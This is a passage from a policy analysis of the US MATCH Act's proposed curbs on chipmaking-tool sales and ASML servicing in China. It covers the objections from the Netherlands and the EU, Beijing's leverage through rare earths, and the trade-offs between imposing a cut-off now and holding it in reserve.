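The Senate sponsors mostly argue that the present rules are unfair and full of gaps. American toolmakers have to turn away business that Dutch and Japanese companies can accept, so China gets the tools anyway. Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer and Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act* presents the bill as a way to apply the same controls to everyone.

This argument is strongest for etching and deposition, where Tokyo Electron competes directly with American companies. It doesn't fit lithography well, because no American company sells a rival to ASML's machines.

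The American Enterprise Institute argues, by contrast, that if ASML keeps servicing China's machines, they could run indefinitely and undermine every other restriction. It would base servicing bans on what a machine can do, not on who owns it, so that SMIC couldn't have a machine maintained at an unlisted fab and use it for advanced chips. The House substitute partly achieves this by requiring licences to service immersion machines almost anywhere in China.

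The institute admits that such a ban would cause serious friction with the Netherlands and that China would probably retaliate. It therefore recommends using American jurisdiction over Dutch machines only if diplomacy fails.

### ASML and the allies

ASML's executives say a cut-off would give Chinese customers a reason to develop competing machines. ASML could lose up to $9 billion in sales, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). That is close to all the revenue ASML expects from China this year, so it is best read as an upper limit. Under the House substitute, many Chinese fabs could still buy dry machines, and ASML could still get licences to service machines.

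The Dutch government objects mainly to the US dictating its policy, and has called the bill's reach over ASML unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc (2026), in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, the trade minister, told parliament on 26 November that if Congress passed the bill, he would ask the US administration "to not enforce it". He also warned of damage to chip industries in other European countries and said he was discussing a common response with his European colleagues (Stan (2026), in *Dutch minister says US chip curbs bill puts Europe at a disadvantage*). IO+ reported that he was due in Washington for talks on 9 and 10 December.

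Maroš Šefčovič, the EU's trade commissioner, similarly says that allies should agree on export restrictions through consultation. The EU could go further, because a 1996 regulation lets it forbid European companies to comply with foreign sanctions laws that it lists. If it listed the MATCH Act, ASML would have to break either European or American law.

A similar clash occurred in 1982, when the Reagan administration ordered American companies and their European subsidiaries to stop work on a Soviet gas pipeline. Western European governments told the companies to keep working, and Reagan withdrew the order within months. ChinaTalk calls the comparison imperfect because Washington has been negotiating with the Dutch and Japanese for years, and because European leaders saw the pipeline as vital to their energy security.

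The United States also has more power over ASML than it had over the pipeline's builders, because Cymer makes light sources for ASML in California. But cutting off all of ASML's American parts would badly hurt American companies, because ASML could no longer supply TSMC, Samsung or Intel, whose chips those companies need. A threat to block a few parts bound for China is therefore more credible than a threat to ASML's whole business.

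Japan's toolmakers may have more to lose than ASML in the long run. China can't replace ASML's best machines soon, so its fabs would probably return to ASML if the restrictions ended. But a Chinese fab that replaced Tokyo Electron's etching tools with Naura's or AMEC's might never switch back. Removing cryogenic etching from the House bill helps Tokyo Electron, which makes cryogenic etching tools, as does its American rival Lam Research. The limits on sales to restricted fabs would still apply to all of Tokyo Electron's tools, though.

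### Beijing's counter-leverage

China's embassy in Washington said in April that the United States was coercing other countries into a "technological blockade", according to Reuters. In July, the embassy warned against "arbitrary disruption and damage" to global supply chains, Chow reports.

China can cause such disruption itself. It dominates the supply of rare earths, which go into the magnets in electric motors. In 2025 it used that power to get the US government to drop its licence requirement for chip-design software and suspend the Affiliates Rule.

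Beijing may also have won a broader pause. The US updated its controls on chips and chipmaking tools annually from 2022, but ChinaTalk finds no substantive update since December 2024. The trade talks are one possible reason. Another is that the Trump administration has been more willing than its predecessor to allow sales of AI chips to China.

The suspension of the Affiliates Rule ends on 10 January 2027. If Congress passed the MATCH Act in December, American officials would have to negotiate an extension just after the law had angered Beijing.

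ChinaTalk suggests that a law from Congress might provoke less retaliation than an order from the president, because American negotiators could say that they had no power to change it. Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, has told Congress that he finds it useful to refer Chinese complaints to lawmakers. But Beijing would suffer the same losses whoever wrote the rule, and it knows that the president can veto a bill or approve licences. The softer House version gives it more reason to retaliate, because American officials could still make concessions.

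### Using the leverage or keeping it

Supporters and opponents of a cut-off can both be right. Supporters say the United States should use its leverage before China learns to do without foreign help, while opponents say a cut-off would make China learn faster.

Suppose China needs ten more years at its present pace to replace ASML's machines, parts and engineers, and that a complete cut-off would double the pace. A cut-off today would then last five years before China caught up. If the United States waited three years, China would have seven years of work left, and the cut-off would last only

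(10 − 3) / 2 = 3.5 years.

Faster substitution shortens the effect of any cut-off, but it isn't a reason to delay one. A government that wants to deny China as many years of production as possible would only lose some of those years by waiting. ASML's argument applies to the later years, because after an immediate cut-off China would be independent in five years instead of ten, and the United States would have nothing to threaten it with for the last five.

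The value of those later years depends on what the threat to stop servicing can achieve. If credible, it might discourage China from cutting off rare earths or give Washington leverage in a crisis over Taiwan. It achieves little if the United States would never carry it out. Governments that believe the next few years will decide who leads in AI also have good reason to prefer five years of denial now.

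Keeping the threat of a servicing ban in reserve also has a drawback. The longer Congress debates the ban, the less it is likely to achieve, because China knows what to prepare for. Chinese fabs rushed to buy immersion machines when they expected new rules, and they have now had eight months since April to stockpile parts and train their own repair teams.

China's use of rare earths suggests a middle way. It restricted supplies, won concessions and then relaxed the restrictions while keeping the ability to reimpose them. Foreign buyers now have a reason to find other suppliers, but they can't do so quickly. Servicing could work similarly, since a government can withhold a licence for a few months and then grant it. A short interruption would also show how well Chinese fabs cope without servicing, which nobody outside them knows. But the fabs would also learn from it, and some would permanently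 hire ASML's local engineers.

The original Senate bill would stop both new sales and servicing, while the House substitute would largely stop sales of immersion machines and leave decisions on servicing to officials. The House limits on sales would hinder new memory and mature-chip fabs and give China's own lithography project more customers, but SMIC has enough machines to continue making AI chips. Servicing matters more than new sales for limiting AI chips in the short run, and the House version leaves it to an administration that has often preferred to bargain.

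A licence system could still be useful if officials attached conditions. They could allow servicing at memory and mature-chip fabs only if ASML reported where each machine was and what it was making, and refuse it at SMIC's 7nm lines. ASML's engineers are among the few outsiders who regularly see these machines, and a complete ban would end their visits. Fabs could pass spare parts from an approved site to a forbidden one, so the conditions would have to cover parts as well as visits.
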